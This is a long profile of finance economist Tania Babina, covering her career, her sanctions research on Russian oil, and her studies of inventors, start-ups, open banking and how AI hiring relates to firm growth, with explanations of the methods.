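# Tania Babina: career and research of a finance economist who studies AI in firms

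## Education and academic posts, from Kharkiv to Maryland

Tania Babina is a finance economist at the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business. She studies where innovation and new companies come from, and how new technology affects firms and their workers. Much of her recent work is about artificial intelligence (AI). In her best-known paper, published in 2024, she, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex Xi He and James Hodson measured AI in American companies by looking for workers with AI skills. They found that companies that added more of these workers grew faster. According to the school's profile *Tania Babina*, it was the most cited paper published that year in the top three finance journals, though the school gives no citation count. The paper probably appealed to other researchers because company accounts rarely show AI as a separate item, and it gave them a way to compare firms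 across many industries.

Babina's main field is corporate finance, the study of how companies raise and use money, including whether they borrow or sell shares, which projects they fund, and what happens when they cannot pay their debts. A branch called labor and finance studies workers too. Its researchers ask, for instance, whether a firm in financial trouble loses its best people, or whether employees who leave take ideas with them to start their own companies. Such research usually requires records that follow individual workers from employer to employer, and Babina has used confidential U.S. Census Bureau files of this kind. Her work reflects a view she gave in a Columbia Business School profile, that "human capital is the most important source of innovation." Human capital means the skills and knowledge of a firm's workers.

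### Training in Ukraine, Alabama and North Carolina

Babina earned a bachelor's degree in economics, summa cum laude, from the National Technical University KhPI in Kharkiv, Ukraine, in 2005. She also worked in Kharkiv as a project coordinator at the Centre for Strategic Design in 2004 and 2005. In 2008 she earned a master's degree in finance from the University of Alabama. These dates come from the curriculum vitae she posted in July 2023 (Babina 2023).

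From 2008 to 2009, during the financial crisis, Babina was a balance sheet analyst at Regions Financial, a bank in Birmingham, Alabama. She forecast net interest income for a $140 billion balance sheet. Net interest income is the difference between what a bank earns on its loans and securities and what it pays to depositors and other lenders. She has also passed all three exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification, which investment professionals take.

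Babina began a doctorate in finance at the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School in 2011 and finished it in 2016. While there, she worked as a research assistant for professors Anil Shivdasani, Christian Lundblad and Geoffrey Tate. She has since co-written research with Lundblad on state taxes and the municipal bond market, and with Tate on how connections between companies helped some of them survive the Great Depression. Tate later became chair of Maryland's finance department.

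### Columbia and Maryland

In July 2016 Babina became an assistant professor in the finance division of Columbia Business School in New York. When welcoming that year's new faculty, the school gave her first name as Tetyana and described her research as being at the intersection of corporate finance, labor economics and entrepreneurship. It said her long-term aim was to understand how human capital affects the boundaries of a firm, meaning why some work is done inside a company and some outside it.

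An assistant professorship of this kind is a tenure-track post. The university hires a young researcher for a limited number of years, and then senior colleagues, with advice from scholars elsewhere, decide whether to grant tenure, a permanent appointment. Someone who does not get it normally has to leave. Earning tenure can take many years. Silvia Bellezza, a marketing scholar, arrived at Columbia in 2015 and earned tenure eight years later, according to the university's *Business School Faculty Tenured in 2023*.

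Much of the decision depends on publication in a few selective journals. Because journals are slow, economists first release a study as a working paper, which anyone can read, cite and criticize before a journal accepts it. Its results may still change, sometimes substantially, after a journal's reviewers ask for more tests. Babina's list from July 2023 included eight papers in print or accepted, among them three in the *Review of Financial Studies* and one in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. It also included five working papers, two of which had received a journal's request for revision. By then, the *Journal of Financial Economics* had accepted the AI paper but not yet printed it, and the four co-authors had presented it at more than thirty conferences and seminars.

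The University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business announced Babina's hiring on March 7, 2024, in *Smith Hires New Marketing, Finance, Information Technology Faculty* (2024). She was then an assistant professor at Columbia and was due to start at Maryland that fall. She joined at the higher rank of associate professor, according to the Smith School's *Finance News* (2025), and with tenure, according to *Tania Babina, PhD*, a speaker's page at Drexel's LeBow business school. The Smith School still listed her as associate professor of finance in late November 2026.

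### Affiliations, teaching and conferences

Babina also belongs to two research networks whose names appear on many of the papers in her field. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), founded in 1920, describes itself in *The Reporter* (2026) as a "private, nonprofit research organization." Its affiliates keep their university jobs and gain a place in one of its research programs, along with the meetings and widely read working paper series that go with it.

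The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) named Babina a faculty research fellow in the spring of 2023, in its program on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship (NBER, 2023). Its president appoints fellows on the advice of the program directors, and fellows need not have tenure. Research associates, the higher rank, must have tenure, and the board of directors must approve them. Babina was one of 49 fellows the board promoted to that rank at a meeting in September 2025 (NBER, 2025). The NBER then had 1,576 research associates and 270 fellows, so the title marks good standing in the profession more than rare distinction. Babina is also a research fellow at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London, which has its own series of working papers, called discussion papers.

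Babina has mainly taught entrepreneurial finance, which covers how young companies raise money when they have few assets and a short track record. At Columbia, she first taught it in a course that also covered private equity (investment in companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange), then as a separate course from 2019 to 2023. She has also taught corporate finance.

By 2023, Babina had refereed for ten journals, checking other researchers' papers and advising editors on whether to publish them. The *Review of Financial Studies* gave her its Distinguished Referee Award in 2021.

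She also helps to run the Labor and Finance Conference and the AI in Finance Conference, which began at Columbia on June 10 and 11, 2024, in partnership with the *Review of Financial Studies*. The program, in Columbia Business School's *Columbia & RFS AI in Finance Conference* (2024), already covered a wide range of topics. James Choi and co-authors presented experiments with AI debt collectors, and Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim presented a study of software that sets apartment rents. Babina chaired a session on how AI affects relationship lending, in which a bank relies on its long acquaintance with a borrower.

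The conference moved to Maryland after Babina did, and its second edition was held there on June 10, 2025. Babina and Ansgar Walther of Imperial College London chaired the program, and two of her co-authors on the AI paper, Fedyk and He, sat on the committee. The call for papers was for studies explicitly about how people and firms in the market use AI, on topics ranging from credit decisions and trading to the replacement of workers and the risk of financial instability (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *The AI in Finance Conference*). The final program had eight papers (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *The AI in Finance Conference*, 2025). They included one in which Alejandro Lopez-Lira let AI agents compete in a simulated stock market and one by Bryan Seegmiller and co-authors on AI and the labor market.

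The Smith School set the third conference for June 8, 2026. The schedule in the school's *Artificial Intelligence and Finance* lists no papers or chairs, and Babina's faculty profile credits her with only the 2024 and 2025 conferences, so her role in the third is uncertain.

The *Conference Agenda* for the 2025 Cavalcade, the annual meeting of the Society for Financial Studies, lists Babina as chair of a session on data and AI. The session included one of her own papers, on AI and the risks that firms carry.

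### Work on Ukraine and Russian oil

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led Babina, a Ukrainian national, to co-found Economists for Ukraine with researchers at Berkeley, Emory and the University of Illinois. The group helps provide humanitarian support for civilians. Yuriy Gorodnichenko, a macroeconomist at Berkeley, was another founder, according to Ukrainian Science Diaspora's *Macroeconomics and Ukraine's Reconstruction Plan* (2026).

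Two of Babina's collaborators on the AI research, Fedyk and Hodson, were part of this effort. Kyiv School of Economics' *List of Advisory Council* names Fedyk as a co-founder of Economists for Ukraine and links Hodson to it through the AI for Good Foundation, a charity. Hodson was the foundation's chief executive and Fedyk its chief economist when it organized aid for Ukraine in 2022 (AI for Good Foundation, *Humanitarian Aid 2.0*, 2022). All three also wrote opinion pieces. Fedyk's list of articles includes three from March and April 2022 that Babina and Hodson co-wrote, two in the Ukrainian outlet *Vox Ukraine* and one in *The Washington Post*. In the *Post* article, they warned readers against pinning their hopes on Putin's overthrow.

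Separately, Babina joined the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions, which is based at Stanford University. "I'm not a trade economist, but I've learned," she said of the work. Michael McFaul, a former U.S. ambassador to Russia, led the group with Andriy Yermak, then the head of President Zelensky's office. The group drafts proposals for governments, and Stanford FSI's *The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions* calls for wider sanctions until Russian forces leave Ukraine. According to a 2022 paper by the group, members take part in a private capacity but consult officials, especially those in the Ukrainian government. Babina told Columbia that governments had implemented 70 percent of the group's suggestions. That is a member's own estimate, and even if it is right, it is hard to know how many of those measures governments would have taken anyway.

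The learning led to a 2023 research paper, *Assessing the Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, which Babina wrote with Benjamin Hilgenstock, Oleg Itskhoki, Maxim Mironov and Elina Ribakova. They used detailed Russian customs records to see what happened after December 5, 2022, when a European Union embargo on seaborne Russian crude oil and a price cap from the Group of Seven (G7) countries both took effect. Under the cap, Western companies could ship or insure Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The cap was meant to keep the oil flowing, so that world prices would not jump, while Russia earned less from each barrel.

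They found that Russia redirected its crude, chiefly to India, China and Turkey, but had to accept large discounts in the parts of the market where the embargo had removed European demand. The sanctions came too late to have much effect on 2022 as a whole. Pingen (2023), summarizing the paper in *Study on Impact of International Sanctions on Russian Oil Exports*, reports record Russian exports of $532 billion and a record trade surplus of $316 billion for that year. Refined products such as diesel looked more vulnerable, because sellers could not redirect them from Europe so easily. Babina and colleagues therefore expected the EU's embargo on those products, which began in February 2023, to hurt Russia. They also recommended a lower price cap and stricter enforcement.

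*Russian Oil Exports Under International Sanctions*, a follow-up that April by Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, including Babina (2023), strengthened the case for enforcement. At Kozmino, a Russian port on the Pacific, oil sold for around $73 a barrel in the first quarter of 2023, and 96 percent of it sold above the $60 limit. Yet a substantial share of Russian shipments used ships that Western companies owned or insured, which the cap should have prevented at such prices. Together, the two papers suggest that lost European demand lowered prices more than the cap did, at least in those months. Babina and her coauthors thank McFaul and other members of the sanctions group for comments, so the research and the advocacy were closely connected, and the call for tougher enforcement fits the group's program. The customs figures are a different kind of evidence, though, and some of them show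 the sanctions failing. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Energy Economics* in 2026.

FREE Policy Briefs, a series from a network of economics institutes, cites the 2023 paper as evidence that the cap and the embargo together worked as intended at first. The series attributes the cap's later weakening to sellers who falsified their paperwork and to Russia's growing reliance on a "shadow fleet" of tankers without Western insurance. By early January 2025, only 15 percent of the crude oil tankers leaving Russian ports still had such insurance.

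## Research on labor, innovation and corporate finance

The oil papers compared a market before and after new sanctions took effect, so it is unclear how much would have changed without them. In most of her research on workers and companies, Babina addresses this problem by adding a comparison group of places, firms or people that the event did not affect. The events range from a banking collapse to a new law on customer data.

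### How the comparisons work

*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) studies American inventors during the Great Depression. Patents by independent inventors, who worked outside companies, fell by an average of 35 percent in seven leading centers of invention where banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933. They fell by less than 10 percent in the seven leading centers without bank suspensions. If the distressed centers would have lost 10 percent anyway, the banking crisis accounts for the other 25 percentage points. Economists call this common method difference-in-differences.

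A weakness of the method is that it assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have moved in step without the crisis. Researchers can't observe the distressed counties without their crisis, but they can look at earlier years. In an event study, they measure the gap between the groups in each period before and after the event. If the gap is steady beforehand and widens when the event happens, the event is a more believable cause. If it was already widening, something else was probably going on. Even a steady gap beforehand can't rule out another shock that hit the same group at the same time.

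### Inventors in the Great Depression

Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti used the fourteen counties only as an illustration. Their main estimate compares counties within the same state, using about 1.4 million patents from 1910 to 1949. Independent patenting fell about 13 percent in counties with at least one bank suspension, relative to counties with none. Their event study shows no difference in trend between the two groups before 1930. Patenting then dropped suddenly in the counties with suspensions, and the gap lasted for 70 years.

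Independent inventors produced about 65 percent of American patents between 1910 and 1929. Thomas Edison had patented his light bulb as an independent inventor. Like the founders of technology companies today, these inventors raised money to start a business, or sold or licensed their inventions. Their share of patents fell to 42 percent over the next two decades. Large companies' share was already growing before the Depression, so the question was whether the Depression sped up the change.

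Patenting seems to have shifted toward large established firms in the harder-hit counties, where their patents rose by 6.4 percent relative to other counties while patents by new firms fell by 3.4 percent. Babina and colleagues linked inventors to census records and found that, among those working alone, patenting fell most for the young and inexperienced. The same groups contributed much of the increase at large firms, which suggests that companies hired inventors who could no longer manage on their own. In the county around Cleveland, independent patents fell by 30 percent in the 1930s while company patents rose by 14 percent. Most of the lost patents were ones that later inventors would seldom have cited, so the loss to innovation was probably smaller than the drop in patent numbers would imply.

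The reason bank trouble hurt independent inventors is less clear, because they rarely borrowed from banks. They got most of their money from wealthy people nearby, whom bankers helped them meet. A bank suspension may therefore indicate that inventors had lost local funding and contacts. Independent patenting also fell in counties where farmland lost more of its value, but unemployment and falling retail sales did not predict a decline. In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies* in November 2023, Babina and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to lost access to finance. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because financial and economic trouble usually occurred together, and the unemployment figures come from 1937, well after the worst years.

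### Employees who take ideas with them

Inventors moved into large firms during the Depression. Babina studied movement in the opposite direction in *Destructive Creation at Work* (2019), the only paper on her 2023 list that she wrote alone. She asked what happens to a promising project when the company that employs its developers runs short of money. In some classic theories, the project is abandoned. For instance, a heavily indebted firm may not invest because its creditors would collect most of the gains. In other theories, the project depends partly on what the workers know, so they can leave and continue it elsewhere.

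Babina linked the accounts of public companies to the Census Bureau's worker records for 25 states and the District of Columbia. She counted people as founders or key early employees if, three years later, they were among the five highest earners at a new firm. About 1.5 percent of employees made that move. She then compared companies in industries that had suddenly slumped, according to how much debt they had when the slump began. Where debt was higher by about 21.5 percent of assets (one standard deviation), departures to start-ups were 21 percent higher, or about 1.8 percent of employees.

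Departures to other established companies did not rise significantly. Babina attributes this to the risk that another employer, on hearing an idea, may simply use it. She gives the example of Ford, which appropriated Robert Kearns's intermittent windshield wiper.

Several findings support the view that departing employees took valuable ideas with them. The effect was larger in high-tech and service industries, where much of a firm's value lies in what its employees know, and absent in manufacturing. High-wage workers accounted for most of it, and their start-ups grew faster than typical ones. The effect also came mainly from states less willing to enforce noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining or founding a competitor for a year or two.

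The title reverses Joseph Schumpeter's "creative destruction," in which new companies destroy old ones. Here, trouble at old companies helps create new ones. For every 100 jobs, distressed workplaces lost 11.3 and the resulting start-ups created 3.8, about a third as many. This is a rough estimate, and the new jobs may not have gone to the people who lost the old ones. The records do not separate layoffs from resignations, and they omit California and Massachusetts, where start-ups are especially important.

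A company can also lose ideas when it has plenty of money. Babina and Sabrina Howell of New York University studied what happens when companies spend more on research and development (R&D). Babina told Chupaska (2019), in *R&D Is a Startup Launchpad*, that they expected corporate R&D to be "an important source of ideas for employees." In *Entrepreneurial Spillovers from Corporate R&D*, they again used Census records, but compared each company with itself in years of higher and lower R&D. In their example, this means comparing Google with itself rather than with Walmart.

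A doubling of R&D predicted 8.4 percent more employee departures to start-ups. It had no measurable effect on moves to established firms or on how many employees stayed. Over the whole sample, larger increases in R&D were associated with 8,291 additional start-ups, or 7.7 percent of all employee-founded start-ups.

These start-ups were usually in a different industry from the parent company, which very rarely invested in or bought them. In the published version, Babina and Howell (2024) conclude that employees were probably taking ideas of little value to the company that paid for the research. A mapping company, for example, might have no use for a farming application of its software. If so, the departures are more a benefit to the wider economy than a theft from the employer.

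The main difficulty is that a technological breakthrough could both lead a company to spend more on R&D and prompt its employees to start businesses. Babina and Howell therefore also looked at changes in R&D that followed changes in tax credits, and again found more start-ups. They consider this a useful check but acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out other causes.

### University researchers and federal money

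In 2004, the U.S. government cut a defense agency's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023) tested whether private money can substitute for federal funding of university research. Babina's co-authors included Howell and Alex Xi He, who also works with her on AI.

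Babina and her coauthors used records of every research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017, linked to patents, publications and tax records. They looked for federal programs whose funding fell by at least 40 percent in a year and later recovered. They compared about 1,300 researchers who had relied mainly on such a program with 16,700 researchers in programs that had no cut of that size. The programs recovered in less than three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed about 28 percent lower on average.

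| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Chance of joining a brand-new high-tech company in a given year | Down about 80 percent |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Number of publications | Down about 15 percent |

The first two percentages are large partly because both events are rare. In an average year, about 23 researchers in 10,000 joined a new high-tech company, and the same proportion had a patent. The event studies for these two outcomes show no difference in trend before the cuts. The event study for publications is much noisier, so that result is less certain.

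Researchers patented more after cuts to their federal funding, but the additional patents were mostly of lower quality, as measured by later citations. Babina and colleagues think the source of the money explains much of the pattern. In fields with any private funding, researchers' private funding rose by 29 percent after the cuts. Companies that sponsor research often claim rights to the results, whereas federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish them or start a business. When a private company owned a patent, that company was the researcher's own sponsor in over 40 percent of cases, compared with the 1.6 percent expected by chance.

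The publication data cover only biomedicine, and a temporary cut to one program is different from a long decline across all of them. However, *Retreating from Science*, by Gross and co-authors, reports similar results for a longer decline, the military's withdrawal from university research in the 1970s. Some of the scientists who lost that support became more likely to patent, but innovation that drew on science appears to have fallen overall.

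### Open banking and customer data

New financial companies need data as well as money. A bank can see what its customers earn, spend and owe, which helps it judge who will repay a loan. Open banking lets customers have the bank share those records with other banks or with fintechs, companies that provide financial services through new technology. Babina told Columbia Business School that friends had wondered why she was studying open banking, since they thought it would never come to the United States.

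Babina, Greg Buchak and Will Gornall collected open banking rules in 168 countries. By October 2021, 49 had adopted open banking policies and 31 more were discussing them. Because countries acted at different times, the researchers could compare adopters with countries that had not yet adopted. In *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (2021), they found that venture capital investment in fintechs rose by 50 percent after adoption. Countries that required banks to share data drove the increase.

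Five more economists joined the study before publication, and the abstract of the April 2024 version no longer gives the 50 percent figure, although the finding that investment rose remains. The *Journal of Financial Economics* published the paper, by Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, in 2025. In slides from that year, Babina and colleagues report more investment deals in lending, consumer finance and several other kinds of fintech. They found no effect for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, for which bank records are less useful. The estimate for payments companies was too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

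The new co-authors also added evidence from Britain, where a policy required the nine largest banks to share the data of businesses with annual sales below £25 million. Businesses under the limit became 1.53 percentage points more likely than those above it to borrow from a new lender, a 29 percent increase on the average rate of 5.3 percent. Most of the new lenders were not banks. The policy helped businesses that had borrowed before more than those with no credit history.

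The British cutoff is stronger evidence than the comparison of countries, since governments choose when to adopt open banking. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues found that adoption was more likely where people trusted fintechs with their data, and such places may attract fintech investors anyway. This is less worrying because the trends did not differ beforehand. Neither comparison can show whether customers as a whole are better off, so the economists built a mathematical model. In it, everyone gains when companies use the data for financial advice. When lenders use it for loans, risky customers may face higher prices, and people who keep their data private may be suspected of having something to hide. Under the model's main assumptions, the benefits of more competition outweigh these harms for all customers, but different assumptions could change that result.

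Babina's friends were wrong about the United States. In July 2021, President Biden encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to consider open banking rules, and the government finalized a rule in October 2024. The first version of the paper is dated September 2021, so it probably did not prompt Biden's order. Any influence on the rule is hard to trace.

Babina has applied similar comparisons to other policies. With Simcha Barkai and three other co-authors, she found that after the Justice Department brought antitrust lawsuits in a local industry, employment in that industry grew relative to the same industry in other states. With Pat Akey, Buchak and Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, she found that the incomes of workers and capital owners both rose in states where the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling overturned bans on corporate political spending, relative to states that had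 no such bans.

The studies of inventors, employees and university researchers find that people carry ideas between organizations, and that access to money affects where those ideas are developed. The work on open banking suggests that access to data matters in a similar way, because a newcomer with a good product may still lose to a bank that knows the customer better. Babina and colleagues connect this to her finding that large firms, which generate more data, also gained more from AI.

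## How the AI research began, with Fedyk, He and Hodson

Babina's work on AI fits her long-standing interest in workers. She told Columbia Business School that most of her papers are about how innovation affects labor or the reverse. Her example was automation, which can put people out of work. AI was an obvious next subject, but in the 2010s economists could rarely tell which companies were using it.

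Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Firms’ Technology Use with Employees’ Job Data*, proposed judging whether a company uses AI by looking at its employees. A firm that employs machine learning engineers is probably using machine learning. The paper also set out the problems with relying on patents or surveys. Patents show which companies invent AI methods, but a bank or a retailer can use AI for years without patenting anything. Survey results depend on who replies and how the questions are worded. The Census Bureau files that Babina had used to study start-ups could not be used for this, because they record where people work and what they earn but not their jobs.

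Cognism, a British company that helps businesses find customers, had gathered hundreds of millions of resumes from public profiles, recruiting agencies and other sources. Fedyk and Hodson were already using this data. In *Trading on Talent* (2020), they followed the careers of about 37 million people who had worked for U.S. public companies. The project won a prize in 2017, so it began at least three years before the AI study became public.

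Fedyk and Hodson found that companies with unusually many employees in fields such as software engineering had higher stock market valuations but lower returns afterward. They think the most likely reason is too much enthusiasm for whichever technical skills were popular at the time. The AI study could have the same problem, since it also found rising valuations at companies that hired people with a fashionable skill.

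### The three co-authors

Anastassia Fedyk is an assistant professor of finance at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies how investors respond to news, and how technology and skilled workers affect companies. Fedyk has a doctorate in business economics from Harvard and a mathematics degree from Princeton, and worked as a researcher and portfolio manager at Goldman Sachs Asset Management before entering academia. In 2016 she wrote an article for *Harvard Business Review* on how managers can tell whether machine learning will solve a business problem.

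Alex Xi He earned a doctorate in economics at MIT in 2019 and joined the University of Maryland as an assistant professor of finance that August, according to his curriculum vitae. His research covers corporate finance, labor and innovation. He also worked with Babina on the study of cuts to federal university funding, and the two became colleagues when she moved to Maryland in 2024.

James Hodson comes from the technology industry. He co-founded and runs the AI for Good Foundation, and he previously led a team of 20 AI researchers at Bloomberg, according to the foundation's *We are AI for Good*. Krohn (2021), in *A.I. for Good*, introduced him as Cognism's chief science officer and a research fellow at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, where he worked on software that processes human language.

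Hodson therefore held a senior post at Cognism, which supplied the resumes, while the research was under way. In the journal article, the four thank Cognism for the data but list Hodson's affiliations as the foundation and the institute, and they declare no competing interests. Babina's 2023 CV, however, lists him under Cognism. The connection is less worrying because the team got similar results using job postings from a different company and has published its data and code.

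There seems to be no public account of how the four met. Fedyk and Hodson had worked together for years, and Babina and He were presenting their university study in 2020, the year the AI paper came out. The team may have formed from these two pairs, but that is a guess.

The paper's original title was *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Industry Concentration*. In August 2020, Columbia Business School's *Hiring Boost* (2020) publicized the paper's early estimates, which linked AI hiring to 14.6 percent more sales and 13.3 percent more employment. The *Journal of Financial Economics* received the paper in May 2022, put the final version online in November 2023 and printed it in January 2024. By then "product innovation" had replaced "industry concentration" in the title, and the estimates were larger.

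### How to count AI workers

The final version, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), uses two datasets. Resumes from Cognism show whom companies employed, and about 180 million online job postings from Burning Glass Technologies show whom they wanted to hire and which skills they asked for.

The postings come first, because the team used them to find out which skills indicate AI work. Other researchers had usually drawn up a list of AI terms in advance, which can easily leave out new ones. Babina and colleagues chose only four core terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. They then calculated how often each of about 15,000 other skills appeared alongside a core term, either among the required skills or in the job title. They call the result the skill's AI-relatedness:

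AI-relatedness = postings that ask for the skill and mention a core AI term ÷ all postings that ask for the skill

The scale runs from 0 to 1. TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, scores 0.9 because 90 percent of the postings that list it also include a core term. Data modeling scores 0.04 and Microsoft Office 0.003.

A posting's score is the average score of the skills it requires, and the posting counts as an AI job if that average is above 0.1. For example, a posting that asks for TensorFlow (0.9), data modeling (0.04) and Microsoft Office (0.003) averages 0.31, so it counts. One drawback of averaging is that a posting that asked for TensorFlow and nine skills as ordinary as Microsoft Office would average only 0.09 and not count. The researchers chose the 0.1 cutoff by judgment after reading samples of postings, but cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.15 gave similar results.

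The team used a different test for resumes, because people describe their jobs in their own words. It took the 67 terms with the highest AI-relatedness and searched for them in each person's job title and job description. It also searched patents from the same year and the next two, and publications and awards from the same year and the next. The team classified someone as an AI worker in that job and year if it found a single match, so someone who wrote "develop chatbots using Python with Tensorflow" would count.

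Finally, Babina and colleagues divide the number of AI workers at a company by all its U.S. employees in the data. They call growth in this share AI investment, although it measures people rather than money. They prefer resumes to job postings for their main results because a company may advertise AI jobs and fail to fill them, or may gain AI workers by buying another company.

AI workers made up only 0.04 percent of employees at public companies in 2007 and 0.29 percent in 2018. The median public company did not increase its share of AI workers between 2010 and 2018, while one in ten increased it by at least 0.35 percentage points. The study therefore largely compares a minority of companies that hired AI specialists with a majority that hired few or none. Larger companies and those with more cash tended to hire more AI workers.

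The measure is hard to check because no better record of companies' AI use existed. The team read samples of the jobs it had classified and found that they did require AI skills. It also compared how the resumes and the postings ranked companies by their share of AI jobs. The rank correlation was 0.27 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2018, where 1 would mean the same order in both. This is only moderate agreement, although it was higher among companies of similar size, industry and location. The two sources evidently capture somewhat different things, but both lead to similar conclusions about growth, which is reassuring.

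### Growth from new products

The main analysis covers 1,052 U.S. public companies. Babina and colleagues left out technology companies because they wanted to study firms that use AI rather than invent it. For each company, they compared the change in its share of AI workers from 2010 to 2018 with its growth over the same period.

They report the results per standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies differ in AI investment. They adjusted for each company's industry, its size, age and cash in 2010, and features of the local workforce such as wages and education. The table shows the additional growth associated with one standard deviation more AI investment, for all the companies and for three groups based on number of employees in 2010.

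| Growth, 2010–2018 | All companies | Smallest third | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5% | −0.1% | 18.3% | 20.4% |
| Employment | 18.1% | −2.1% | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Market value | 22.3% | 0.8% | 17.0% | 24.2% |

Across all companies, the sales figure amounts to about 2 percent more growth a year. The researchers could not distinguish the smallest third's gain from zero. They suggest that large companies benefit more because they have more data for AI systems to learn from. But the middle third did almost as well as the largest, and removing the biggest companies made little difference to the overall result. Judging by the table, companies seem to need a certain size to benefit, but they don't have to be giants.

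The rise in market value could partly reflect the kind of enthusiasm that Fedyk and Hodson had found for other technical skills, but such enthusiasm can't explain the growth in sales and employment.

AI might help a company grow through product innovation or process innovation. Product innovation means creating or improving products. For example, JPMorgan used AI in a trading platform that let customers trade faster and more cheaply. Process innovation means making existing products more cheaply or efficiently, as when the machinery maker Caterpillar used AI to manage its inventory. Companies did both, so the question was which one accounted for the growth.

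Companies that invested more in AI also seem to have created more new products. An increase of one standard deviation in AI investment was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks and about 23 percent more product patents. Companies usually register trademarks when a product is ready to sell. The trademark result is less certain than the patent result. A third test, which measured how much companies' product descriptions changed from year to year, showed no clear link after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

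Patents on processes did not increase, and neither did productivity, whether the researchers measured it as sales per worker or as output for given amounts of labor and capital. Costs rose about as fast as sales. Babina told Columbia Business School that the importance of new products had surprised her, and that the team had so far found no sign of AI replacing labor.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues studied changes in who gets hired, which total employment can hide, in a separate paper, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*. Productivity gains may have been missing because companies often need years to reorganize around a new technology. Babina and colleagues looked for a delayed effect on productivity from AI investment made by 2014 and found none by 2018, but they said gains might still come later.

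### Did AI cause the growth?

Companies that hire AI workers may differ from others in ways that also make them grow. A company with rising sales can afford expensive specialists, in which case growth causes AI investment. Or an ambitious new chief executive might expand the product range and hire AI workers at the same time, so that the growth and the hiring have a common cause.

Babina and colleagues tracked companies year by year to test whether they invested in AI because they were already growing. Companies that invested more in AI had not been growing faster in the previous two years, and their sales grew faster than other companies' only two to three years after the investment. AI investment between 2010 and 2015 also predicted growth between 2015 and 2020. Past growth is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although a company might still hire AI workers because it expects to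 grow.

It is harder to rule out that something else led companies both to invest in AI and to grow. The researchers accounted for companies' earlier growth and their hiring for robotics, other information technology and ordinary data analysis, and the results hardly changed. But they could not measure some possible causes, such as the quality of a new chief executive.

They therefore used the universities where companies already recruited as an instrumental variable, an outside source of differences in AI investment that should have no other connection to growth. For example, of two similar manufacturers in 2010, one might hire engineers from Carnegie Mellon, a leader in AI research, and the other from a university with little AI research. When demand for AI rose sharply, the first could find AI workers more easily, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

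The team identified the universities with the most AI researchers between 2005 and 2009. For each company, it calculated what share of employees with science and engineering degrees in 2010 had graduated from those universities. This share predicted how much the company later invested in AI. The researchers then estimated growth using only the part of AI investment that these old recruiting ties predicted.

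The timing supports the method, because few companies outside the technology sector wanted AI workers in 2010. Business interest spread only from about 2012, after AI programs became much better at recognizing images. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of new graduates who went into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5 percent at universities strong in AI, while it stayed below 0.5 percent at the others. Before 2010, companies with ties to the strong universities had not been growing faster than other companies or increasing their recruitment there.

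With all adjustments, the method gives increases of 32 percent in sales, 33 percent in employment and 36 percent in market value for one standard deviation more AI investment. These estimates are about 50 percent larger than the simple ones, but much less precise. With the usual margin of error, the increase in sales could be anywhere from about 2 percent to about 60 percent, so the method gives much stronger evidence that the effect is positive than of how large it is.

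The main objection is that a university strong in AI is probably strong in other things, so its graduates might help a company grow through good programming or general ability. Babina and colleagues therefore adjusted for companies' ties to universities strong in the rest of computer science and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also left out Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois one at a time, and the results held. These graduates could still have had some other advantage that became valuable at the same time as AI.

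Together, the tests make it likely that AI contributed to the growth. But Babina and colleagues warn against reading their estimates as the return on AI hiring alone. Developing new products also takes data, computers, other staff and money.

### Whole industries

A company can grow by taking customers from its competitors without making its industry any larger. To check for this, the researchers added up sales and employment for the listed companies in each of 275 industries. Industries with one standard deviation more AI investment had about 17 percent more sales and 20 percent more employment, so losses at some companies did not cancel out the gains at others in the same industry. The data can't show whether the gains came at the expense of other industries.

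Industry concentration, the degree to which sales go to the largest companies, rose modestly. The leading company's share of its industry's sales increased by about 1.4 percentage points for each standard-deviation increase in AI investment, though this estimate is only weakly significant. When the team used Census figures that include private companies, it found smaller growth in sales and employment and a larger rise in concentration.

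These industry results are associations, because the researchers did not use the university method for them and industries that invested heavily in AI may have been changing in other ways. The results fit the finding that the smallest companies gained nothing, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison of individual companies.

### Listed companies before generative AI

Listed companies account for only about a quarter of U.S. employment, and even the smallest third of them differ from a typical small business. The study therefore provides little evidence about local shops or young start-ups.

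Its data on AI workers also end in 2018, four years before ChatGPT made generative AI, which produces text and images, widely available. The AI in the study mostly made predictions or sorted information, and companies usually needed specialists to build it or adapt it to their data. Babina and her colleagues searched the resumes for about a hundred ready-made AI products, such as IBM Watson, and including them did not change the results. But a company can now give all its employees an AI assistant without hiring any AI specialists, and a count of AI workers alone could miss that.

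## Later AI studies and public statements on jobs and productivity

In their workforce paper, Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson examined how the mix of employees changed at companies that invested in AI. They used the same resumes and job postings as in the first AI study. The paper became a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book.
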